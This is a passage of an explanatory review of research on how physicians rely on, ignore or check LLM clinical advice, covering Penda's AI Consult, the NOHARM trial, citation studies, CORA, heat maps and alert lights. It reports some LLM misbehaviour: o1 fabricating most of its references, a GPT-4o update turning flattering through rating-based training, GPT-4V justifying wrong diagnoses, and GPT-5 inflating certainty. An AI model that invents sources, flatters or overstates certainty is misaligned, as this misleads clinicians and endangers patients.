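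*Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a separate evaluation of Penda's tool, gives a less favourable picture of how clinicians chose between good and bad advice. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 visits (62%). The LLM made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final notes. The researchers describe this as an asymmetry in favour of harmful advice. But an unchanged note does not always mean the clinician ignored good advice, since some notes need no correction, and a harmful recommendation might match something the clinician had already written. The 58% is also close to the 60% of bad alerts that officers in the trial followed fully or partly.

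### How Penda persuaded its clinicians to respond

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that ended just before the trial, gives more detail on why clinicians disregarded alerts. It compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees helped analyse and report the results.

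Penda tracked the share of visits that were *left in red*, meaning at least one part of the record still had a red signal when the visit ended. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended in red. Clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve them than those who couldn't, even though Penda's own reviewers considered most of the alerts sound.

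Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching its clinicians. A respected clinician at each clinic showed colleagues how to use it, and leaders discussed cases where an alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

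The quality of care also seems to have improved. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. During the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3%), or about 7 fewer errors per 100 visits. They also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The share of patients who said they did not feel better after eight days was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it. This difference was not significant, and most patients gave no answer.

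The study cannot show how much of this improvement came from coaching. Penda fixed the technical problems and coached everyone who had the tool, so no group had the fast tool without coaching. Clinicians also had more practice by then. In the later trial, Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason officers followed so few red alerts in full.

Coaching did not work for every clinician. The tenth of clinicians who responded best to the alerts went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to almost none. Those who responded worst improved for a while and then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost all interest in the tool.

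#### Was it wrong to leave an alert unresolved?

An unresolved red signal often indicated a real problem. The independent physicians found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment signal was still red and in 34% of those where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%.

The physician raters found no meaningful error in about a third of visits with an unresolved treatment alert, and in more than half of those with an unresolved diagnosis alert. In some of these cases, the clinician may have been right to ignore the LLM. The ratings are noisy, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa about 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnostic errors). Still, they give some reason for caution about the trial's 91.8%, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. A clinician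 who skips an optional blood test, for example, has not under-relied on the LLM in a way that matters to the patient.

In other cases, acting on an alert might have saved a life. An infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen, and later died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts did not always display, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult generated similar alerts that the clinician could not see.

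### American physicians with GPT-5.4

The 2026 NOHARM trial tested physicians who had to ask an LLM for advice. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 board-certified US physicians, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases, they could use only conventional references and internet searches without AI. For two others, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. For the remaining two, they could use anything they liked, including AI tools. The order varied, and because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians could not easily distort the comparison.

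Both GPT-5.4 and a free choice of tools improved the plans but, as in Goh's 2024 trial, AI working alone often did better still.

Part of the reason is that many physicians hardly used the LLM. Only 72 of the 101 sent any messages to the GPT-5.4 assistant. The other 29 each had access to it for two cases, so at least 58 of the 202 plans in that condition came from physicians who never wrote to it. Unfamiliarity with AI cannot explain all of this, since only 19 of the 101 said they rarely or never used it. The difference in scores between plans written with and without AI was larger than the difference between conditions, though the physicians who chose to use AI may have been more thorough anyway.

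When physicians did consult GPT-5.4, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Those who sent more did not write better plans (correlation −0.08). Wu and colleagues compared the conversations with the finished plans for 222 cases and found many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that the physicians had left out.

The original report therefore confirms AMBOSS's account that physicians in this trial left valuable advice unused. But AMBOSS says they *ignored* it, which is harder to establish. A physician might disagree with a suggestion, overlook it in a long answer, or agree with it but not write it down. The instructions asked for a complete plan, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may not consider all the counselling and follow-up in the scoring scheme part of their answer. Unused advice would put a real patient at risk only if the physician had disagreed with it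 or overlooked it.

### Why good advice goes unused

Acting on advice takes time. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes for those without. The difference was largest when the tool had responded many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes dealing with its feedback. Penda sees more than a thousand patients a day. A clinician with a full waiting room may decide that a yellow alert about an incomplete history is not worth another three minutes, and may by then be tired enough to dismiss a red alert too.

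**Late advice** is harder to use than early advice. Penda first considered having the LLM check the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient by then and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the checks to earlier points in the visit, but when the tool went live, heavy use slowed it down and its answers came too late. Penda's engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an instant warning about the prescription was too late, and Penda had to coach them to write notes during the visit.

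Alert fatigue was another problem. An early version of AI Consult issued red alerts for missing details of a patient's history that few Penda clinicians recorded. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Penda fixed both faults, but some clinicians still complained of too many prompts and of advice that kept changing during a visit.

Giving advice only on request avoids these interruptions, but clinicians may not ask for it. Penda's first LLM tool, launched in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Similarly, some NOHARM physicians never wrote to GPT-5.4. Neither automatic nor on-request advice guarantees that clinicians will consider the advice they need.

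An LLM's suggestion can also be medically sound but impossible to carry out. Penda's clinicians asked for advice that accounted for locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines. Sometimes the clinician seemed to have a good reason for a decision that the tool flagged. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient could not keep any medicine down.

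Patients' wishes may also make it harder for clinicians to follow good advice. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care outside Penda after receiving a drug that the reviewing physicians considered inappropriate, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. But the result fits a familiar situation in which a patient expects an antibiotic and goes elsewhere if the clinician withholds it. An officer who cancels a prescription because of an alert may have to persuade a disappointed patient.

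These practical obstacles seem to matter more in Kenya than any dislike of AI. In *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) studied a different tool, for chronic diseases, and concluded that the main barrier was friction in clinicians' daily work, partly because clinics still used paper records. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* drew on the views of 42 Penda staff, and according to Agweyu and colleagues, clinical officers saw AI Consult as a helpful addition that left them in charge. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri also welcomes AI Consult's feedback.

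Clinicians can like a tool without always following its advice. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said that it improved their care, and three quarters said that it did so substantially. The 21 who did not respond may have been less enthusiastic. Even after the coaching, one visit in five still ended in red.

Friction in the clinic also cannot explain why the American physicians left out good advice, because they worked on written cases, with no waiting room, drug shortages, pop-ups or patients to disappoint. Some of their omissions may have come from haste or from the scoring, but confidence in their own view is another plausible cause. A physician who has already decided what is wrong with a patient has less reason to ask an LLM, and may read its answer mainly for support. That would fit Everett's trial, in which physicians gained less from the LLM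 if they had already committed to an answer. AI Consult also usually responded after the clinician had written something down, so following a red alert usually meant changing an existing decision.

Physicians are sometimes right to trust their own judgment over the LLM's. Their confidence becomes under-reliance when they are as confident when wrong as when right. Penda's clinicians were surprised by their own rankings, which suggests that some had misjudged how well they were responding to the tool. The NOHARM trial did not record physicians' plans before they consulted GPT-5.4, so it cannot show how often they kept a mistaken first opinion.

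Physicians may also worry about **how colleagues judge them**. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after consulting an LLM might seem less competent to a senior colleague than one who reached the same diagnosis using a textbook. None of these studies tested for that effect. Penda's coaching gave its clinicians the opposite incentive, since colleagues they respected used AI Consult openly and managers praised those who acted on it. Clinicians resolved more alerts after that, but they had also received a faster tool, so we don't know how much their colleagues' approval contributed. In a hospital where senior physicians regard LLMs as a crutch, a junior doctor could ignore a correct warning, or follow it without telling anyone where it came from.

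## Do citations and explanations help physicians tell right answers from wrong ones?

Physicians who reject good advice or follow bad advice often have little to judge it by except how plausible it sounds. Developers try to help by adding citations, which show where a claim comes from, or explanations, which give reasons for it. In the most direct test of citations so far, dermatology physicians became more accurate with an LLM that cited its sources. But when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong answer from the LLM, physicians who had started with the right answer usually gave it up.

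Suppose a chatbot tells the surgeon that a full dose of dabigatran is safe for the woman with a creatinine clearance of 25, and cites a large trial. The chatbot may have invented the trial, or the trial may be real but its researchers excluded patients with kidney function as poor as hers. The surgeon may also see the citation and not read the trial. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, and a tool that does well on one can still fail on another.

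### Does the source exist?

OpenEvidence's references are nearly always real. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They could not confirm that any was fabricated, and they found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references support what OpenEvidence says.

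Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, collected answers to hospital physicians' questions from OpenEvidence and two general chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. OpenEvidence invented none of its references, but 65% of o1's did not exist. Nearly all the invented references in the study came from o1, so GPT-4o must have invented few. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots.

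### Does the source support the sentence?

Even when a cited paper exists, it may not support the statement that cites it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that compares each statement in an LLM's answer with the sources the LLM gave. Its developers used it to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven LLMs' answers to 800 common medical questions. Depending on the LLM, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them.

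The 50% to 90% range sounds worse than it is because a single unsupported statement is enough for an answer to fail. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes three measures: the share of links that open a real page, the share of statements that at least one source supports, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. The range comes from the third measure. If an LLM wrote ten-statement answers and had a 95% chance of supporting each statement, about 40% of its answers would fail. An unsupported statement may also be true, even though the physician cannot confirm it from the source provided.

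OpenEvidence has this problem too, though nobody seems to have measured it on a similar scale. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven early studies, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations. In *Promise or Precaution*, the clinicians rated about 88% of its answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but they scored its argument and evidence at only 75%.

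OpenEvidence's labels and grades do not show whether a study applies to a particular patient. According to OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?*, the tool labels sources that are highly relevant, new or from top journals. Pennic (2026) reports that the grades introduced in July 2026 adapt GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and Cochrane use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. A large randomised trial of dabigatran in a leading journal would probably earn both a label and a high grade, but neither would show the surgeon that the trial had excluded patients like his.

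### Does the physician check?

Ben Shitrit and colleagues also looked at whether physicians are less satisfied with answers that have poor references. Five physicians at a large hospital in southern Israel took part, none with formal training in LLMs. Each physician first put five real dilemmas about patients to all three LLMs and rated the answers. Each then submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to every one, three from LLMs and one that a researcher had written after searching the literature by hand. The four answers had the same layout and similar length and style, and the physicians did not know where each one came from.

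The physicians' satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the references. They were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence, whose references were all real, than with o1, most of whose references were not. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as a cause and conclude that health systems should not depend on physicians to catch bad sources.

The study is weaker evidence of carelessness than this implies, because nobody recorded whether the physicians opened the references. The satisfaction score also covered clarity and length, and one measure of citation quality was the journal's impact factor, which a busy doctor may reasonably ignore. The physicians also had less reason to check the answers, because the ethics board did not let them use the answers in treating patients. They still showed some concern for quality, rating the human answers slightly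 higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010), though the overall scores did not differ significantly.

A direct count of how often physicians open the sources would be more useful, but no one seems to have published one. In interviews, only six of the seventeen German trainees said they opened them. Time is an obvious obstacle. OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 references for each of Lotan's prompts, while the junior doctors whom Ejaz and colleagues shadowed in Wales spent an average of 41 seconds on a search, which is too little time to check even two or three papers.

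### When physicians read every passage

In their dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues required every physician to judge every source, which removed the uncertainty about whether physicians had checked them. They built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which for this study searched 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. A controlling program assessed whether the passages it found were enough to answer the question and, if not, searched again, up to three searches in total. It then passed the ten best passages to an LLM, Llama-4 Scout, which chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

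The 46 participants, from 21 countries, were physicians working in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician:

1. chose an answer alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted;
3. rated each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, regardless of whether she thought the answer was right;
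4. kept or changed her own answer.

The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. By the study's figures, CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so physicians would again have scored higher by copying its answers.

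Overall, they adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong (RAIR) and kept their right answer against wrong advice in 64.6% (RSR). But both figures depended heavily on how they had rated the passages:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
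| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of its corrections, but they also gave up 65% of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. The difference between these rates could be due to chance. Once a passage had satisfied them, physicians seem to have done little more to tell good advice from bad.

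Chanda and colleagues call this *grounding miscalibration*, meaning that the evidence looks stronger than it is. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question. In the surgeon's case, a highlighted sentence might correctly state that full-dose dabigatran prevented more strokes than warfarin. That result would be on topic, but it wouldn't show how the drug affects a woman whose kidney function would have excluded her from the trial.

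It was reasonable for physicians to give weight to the passages, though, because CORA was right more often when a passage seemed to support its answer. Among decisions where exactly one of the two, physician or CORA, was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) with apparent support and in 50 of 75 (67%) without it. Even without apparent support, CORA was therefore right twice as often as the physicians who disagreed with it. By rejecting most of these answers, physicians kept 23 right answers of their own but also 33 wrong ones.

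#### Six reversals that do not fit

The lower row of the table includes only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned. RSR excludes the other six because CORA had chosen the same right answer as the physician, who changed it anyway. Chanda and colleagues do not discuss these cases.

One possible explanation is that physicians had to rate the passages before answering again, and a passage that failed to support a right answer might have made them doubt it. But the published percentages imply that in four of the six cases the physician had rated at least one passage as supportive, so this could explain two at most. Second thoughts or slips on a compulsory online form seem more likely. In the 2013 PubMed experiment by McKibbon and colleagues, physicians abandoned about 6% of their right answers without looking anything up, whereas the six cases here are only 1.3% of the 473 right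 answers that CORA shared.

#### Did the citations cause the deference?

The study cannot show that supportive passages persuaded physicians to accept CORA's answers, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Each physician judged whether a passage was supportive after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already inclined to accept the answer may have rated a vague passage as supportive for that reason, so the passage may not have been what persuaded her.

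The figures for wrong advice also come from very few decisions, 23 with apparent support and 25 without. The 95% intervals for keeping a right answer are 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals do not overlap, so some difference is likely, but it could be much smaller than 57 points.

Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. This assumes that the answer key is always right. The questions come from public exam collections, and a guideline may sometimes contradict the key, especially if one of the two is out of date.

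The study probably made the physicians' task easier than it would be at work. The questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was always on the screen. The researchers used only questions for which CORA's controlling program rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, which excluded more than half of the 4,855 in the collection. They also highlighted the useful sentences. In a clinic, a physician would have to find those sentences herself, often in a paper that matched her question less closely.

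The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so that physicians would judge the text alone. Real tools display those names, and a famous name could make a weak passage more convincing.

No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear how much the passages contributed to the rise in accuracy. They may have contributed little, because searching for documents raised Llama's own accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points in a separate test on exam questions. The same LLM could therefore have given physicians almost equally good advice without sources. Searching raised accuracy more, by 10.9 points, on open-ended questions based on case reports that appeared after the LLM's training. Those questions are closer to the cases for which physicians seek help, but the physicians in this study did not answer them.

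Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people without medical training placed more trust in LLM answers that had citations, even when the citations were random. The experiment measured self-reported trust, and CORA's physicians may be less easily influenced. But random citations don't help readers judge whether an answer is correct, so the result suggests that the mere presence of citations makes answers seem somewhat more credible.

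### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Before LLMs, most research on explaining AI advice to physicians concerned medical images. Many image-reading programs produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced their advice. If the map highlights an irrelevant area, a physician should be able to notice and discount the advice. US regulators encouraged this approach by asking developers to make a program's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

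Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones. The study included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used a patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with a reasonably accurate program and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased program predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the program's predictions.

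| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard program | +2.9 |
| Standard program with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased program | −11.3 |
| Biased program with heat map | −9.1 |

When the biased program judged patients by age, its heat maps made the fault visible by highlighting bone density and other signs of age outside the lungs. Yet clinicians who saw the heat maps did only 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heat maps may therefore have undone much of the harm or none of it.

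Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A patch of colour over the collarbone warns a clinician only if they realise that the program is estimating the patient's age. Otherwise, they may take it for a technical quirk.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. According to Chanda and colleagues, heat maps led radiologists to defer to the AI sooner, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. Faster agreement is welcome when the AI is right, but it leaves less time to notice a mistake.

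Other research is more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants diagnosed melanoma more accurately with AI predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and more experienced dermatologists gained at least as much as others. This result is for overall accuracy, so it does not show whether explanations helped participants reject wrong predictions.

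*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, and explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of them. Only six studies measured safety. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Explanations seem to make clinicians trust a system more, but it is still largely unknown whether that trust matches the system's accuracy.

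### Explanations written by an LLM

A plain-language explanation spares physicians from having to interpret a patch of colour, but a fluent one may persuade them whether or not it is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* study of skin conditions mentioned earlier, describes a test of this with 153 primary care physicians. Each physician saw twelve photographs, without any patient history, and was asked for up to three possible diagnoses. An image program suggested a diagnosis that was right about 79% of the time.

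Some physicians saw only the image program's suggested diagnosis and its confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis the image program had given.

An explanation is unlikely to expose a mistake when GPT-4V writes it for a diagnosis that another program has already made. In a parallel experiment with 623 members of the public, the program misdiagnosed one harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V gave reasons that fitted the wrong diagnosis, including that one half of the mole did not match the other. GPT-4V's explanations were associated with the largest gain in participants' accuracy when the program was right (13.4 points) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points). A chatbot that explains its own diagnosis works differently, and its explanations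 may or may not be better at exposing mistakes.

Physicians gained least from GPT-4V's explanations. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. An AI suggestion alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a suggestion with GPT-4V's explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians did best with no explanation. But Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

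Xu and colleagues credit expertise for the physicians' accuracy holding steady when the program was wrong, whatever kind of explanation it gave. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had very little room to fall. Each saw on average two or three photographs with a wrong suggestion. If they did as well on these as on the rest, all 153 together would have had about 44 right answers that a wrong suggestion could change, or about eleven for each kind of explanation. Qazi's physicians, who did much worse with planted errors, were working on cases where many more of them could have been right.

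Xu and colleagues found better support for the role of expertise when they gave the same task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as *deferential* if they got diagnoses right only when the program was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But a physician who ignored the program and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every photograph that came with a wrong suggestion, and could then count as deferential. The measure therefore picks up lack of skill as well as deference, which makes it less surprising that deferential physicians did worse without AI.

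One result does suggest that GPT-4V's explanations helped physicians judge answers. Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much more closely with the explanations (correlation 0.49) than without AI (0.08; p = 0.018 for the difference), even when GPT-4V was wrong. Physicians who know they are unsure can ask a colleague or order a test. Participants in this experiment could do neither, so their scores would not reflect any such benefit.

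### Does it help to answer first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Half gave a diagnosis before seeing it and then answered again. The other half saw it before answering, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. Xu told Columbia DBMI that this order produced "particularly strong deference" even in physicians.

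That figure comes from few physicians. The study split 153 of them among four kinds of explanation and two orders, so about 19 saw each combination, and a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 2.0 points lower, with an interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 higher. According to the abstract, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. That is plausible, but the physicians' results only weakly support it.

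Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In Everett's trial, however, physicians who saw the LLM's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The LLM was usually right in that trial, so deferring to it helped.

Choosing an answer before seeing the advice also gives physicians little protection against wrong advice on its own. All the physicians in CORA did this, and they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

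### A citation on an edited page

References for clinicians also carry citations, and most readers probably do not open those either. *Providing Doctors With High-Quality Information* (Kwag, González-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2016) describes the information in such products as "pre-digested". Before the surgeon opens an UpToDate page on dabigatran, its author has read the trial and written a sentence about it, and editors have reviewed the result.

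When an LLM cites a paper for a sentence it has just written, it is quite possible that nobody has checked the sentence against the paper, and nobody will unless the physician does. The citation looks the same as one in an edited reference, so a physician who has learned from years of using such references that she can usually skip this check may also skip it with an LLM, where doing so is less safe.

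An LLM's claims can also be more specific to a patient than those in a conventional reference, and so harder to support with a citation. A reference page might say that full-dose dabigatran prevented more strokes than warfarin in patients with adequate kidney function, and a trial can fully support that. An LLM may write that the full dose is suitable for a 78-year-old woman with a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min who takes an antifungal. Probably no trial has enrolled enough patients like her to support that claim, so the best available citation can support only part of it, and the rest is the LLM's inference.

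Some citations in edited medical references, even in clinical guidelines, do not support the sentences they follow. No one seems to have measured whether physicians treat these citations differently from those in an LLM's answer. CORA's passages came from conventional sources, guidelines and a textbook, but every physician saw them presented as evidence for an LLM's answer. A comparison group that read the same passages without the answer would have shown whether the passages or the answer misled physicians.

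## How are errors caught and corrected, and does that change reliance?

A physician who checks a citation may catch a wrong dose for one patient, but the next physician is safer only if someone also corrects the source. Editors can correct a reference page once for everyone who reads it afterwards. LLM companies have no real equivalent because the model writes each answer afresh, so individual physicians have to catch more of the errors themselves. In one trial, a warning signal beside an LLM's advice raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. There is much less evidence that physicians learn from the results of their own decisions, and researchers disagree about whether long-term use of AI weakens physicians' ability to notice its mistakes.

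### A wrong dose on a reference page

The American label allows the full dose of dabigatran only when a patient's creatinine clearance is above 30. Suppose a reference page lists the threshold as 20 by mistake. A surgeon who followed the page would give the full dose to a woman whose clearance is 25.

If an UpToDate page gives a wrong number for a drug, the editors and reviewers could catch it before a surgeon reads it. If they miss it, a pharmacist may later notice that the page disagrees with the drug's label and write to the editors, who can check the label and correct the number. A surgeon who then opens the page, even from an old bookmark, sees the corrected number. UpToDate pages also show the date of their last update and the month up to which the editors have reviewed the literature.

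Journals usually correct a mistake by publishing an erratum, a separate notice that PubMed links to the article's record. A physician who finds the article through PubMed can therefore see that it contained an error, but a previously saved PDF won't show this.

Neither system does much for physicians who have already acted on an error. A surgeon who read the page last week will probably never learn that it was corrected, and a new date at the top shows that the editors changed something but not what they changed.

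### The same dose in an LLM's answer

If a chatbot gives the surgeon the wrong limit and he notices, he can press the thumbs-down button and explain why. But the model has no single entry for dabigatran that an engineer could edit. The company can train the model further, add an instruction, or let it search for the drug label before answering. Any of these changes may also affect its answers to other questions.

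In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that a company can quickly replace a faulty model for all its users, but also that ratings are a poor way to correct an error such as a wrong dose, because they partly reflect whether users liked the answer.

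A correction to a model may also work for one wording of a question and fail for another. An engineer who asks for the dose at a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min may get the right answer, while a surgeon who pastes in a long history, with the clearance among forty other test results, is still told to give the full dose. The company would have to test many versions of the question to find out. The surgeon's saved conversation also still contains the old answer, whereas his UpToDate bookmark opens the corrected page.

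When a tool that retrieves documents, such as OpenEvidence, gives a wrong answer, the remedy depends on where the error arose. If a paper contained a misprint, the company can replace it with the corrected version, which can improve every later answer that draws on it. If the paper was right but the LLM's answer misrepresented it, replacing documents won't help. OpenEvidence does not number its releases, so a physician who reports an error and later gets a better answer cannot tell whether the company fixed something or the answer varied by chance. The company does not appear to publish a list of corrected answers, and neither it nor OpenAI seems to notify people who received a wrong one.

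### A guideline less than a week old

LLMs can also give advice that was right when they were trained but is now out of date. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measured this by questioning GPT-4 on 3 and 4 April 2024. The World Health Organization had replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver, on 29 March.

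The researchers invented five patients for whom the new guideline's advice differed from the 2015 guideline's. One was a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The 2015 guideline set the treatment threshold at 20,000 units and the new one sets it at 2,000, so only the new one recommends treating him. For each patient, GPT-4 answered once without the new guideline and once with it attached as a file. Seven physicians then judged whether each answer agreed with the new guideline.

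The seven raters judged 51% of the answers to agree without the file and 91% with it (p = 0.017). With five patients, those percentages correspond to 18 and 32 of 35 ratings.

The researchers deliberately chose points on which the advice had changed, so the 51% does not show how often GPT-4 was out of date in general. The old and new advice partly overlap, which could explain why the figure may seem too high for a model that had not seen the new guideline. For a patient with osteoporosis and poor kidney function, for example, both guidelines include the drug entecavir, so an answer based on the old one could be half right, but the raters could only choose yes or no. GPT-4 also always answered first without the file and then with it, in the same session, so its second answer may have benefited from the first attempt.

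Attaching the guideline corrected the answer only in that conversation. Another physician who asked GPT-4 about a similar patient without attaching the file could still have received the 2015 threshold.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and many chatbots now search the web, so the gap today may be much smaller. A newer study, *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, found that GPT-5 followed four European guidelines on bowel endoscopy closely but tended to overstate how certain they were. A cautious suggestion based on weak evidence could therefore reach the physician as a firm rule. Prompting GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of the evidence reduced the problem, though the researchers regard this as a proof of concept.

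### A warning beside the advice

A surgeon treating a patient cannot wait for a company to fix its model, so Qazi and colleagues tested whether showing a warning with the advice would help. They posted the trial as a preprint in June 2026.

Qazi and colleagues gave six vignettes to 72 physicians trained to use LLMs, who could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. As in the group's first trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians shown this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

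#### How the light worked

According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to produce the light in three steps:

1. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
3. They compared the average with ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests. An average below that accuracy gave a red light, an average between it and 100% gave orange, and an average of 100% gave green.

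If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 70% and 60% would average 75% and produce a red light. Ratings of 99%, 97% and 95% would produce an orange one. A green light required complete confidence from all three models, and even then the screen carried a standard safety warning.

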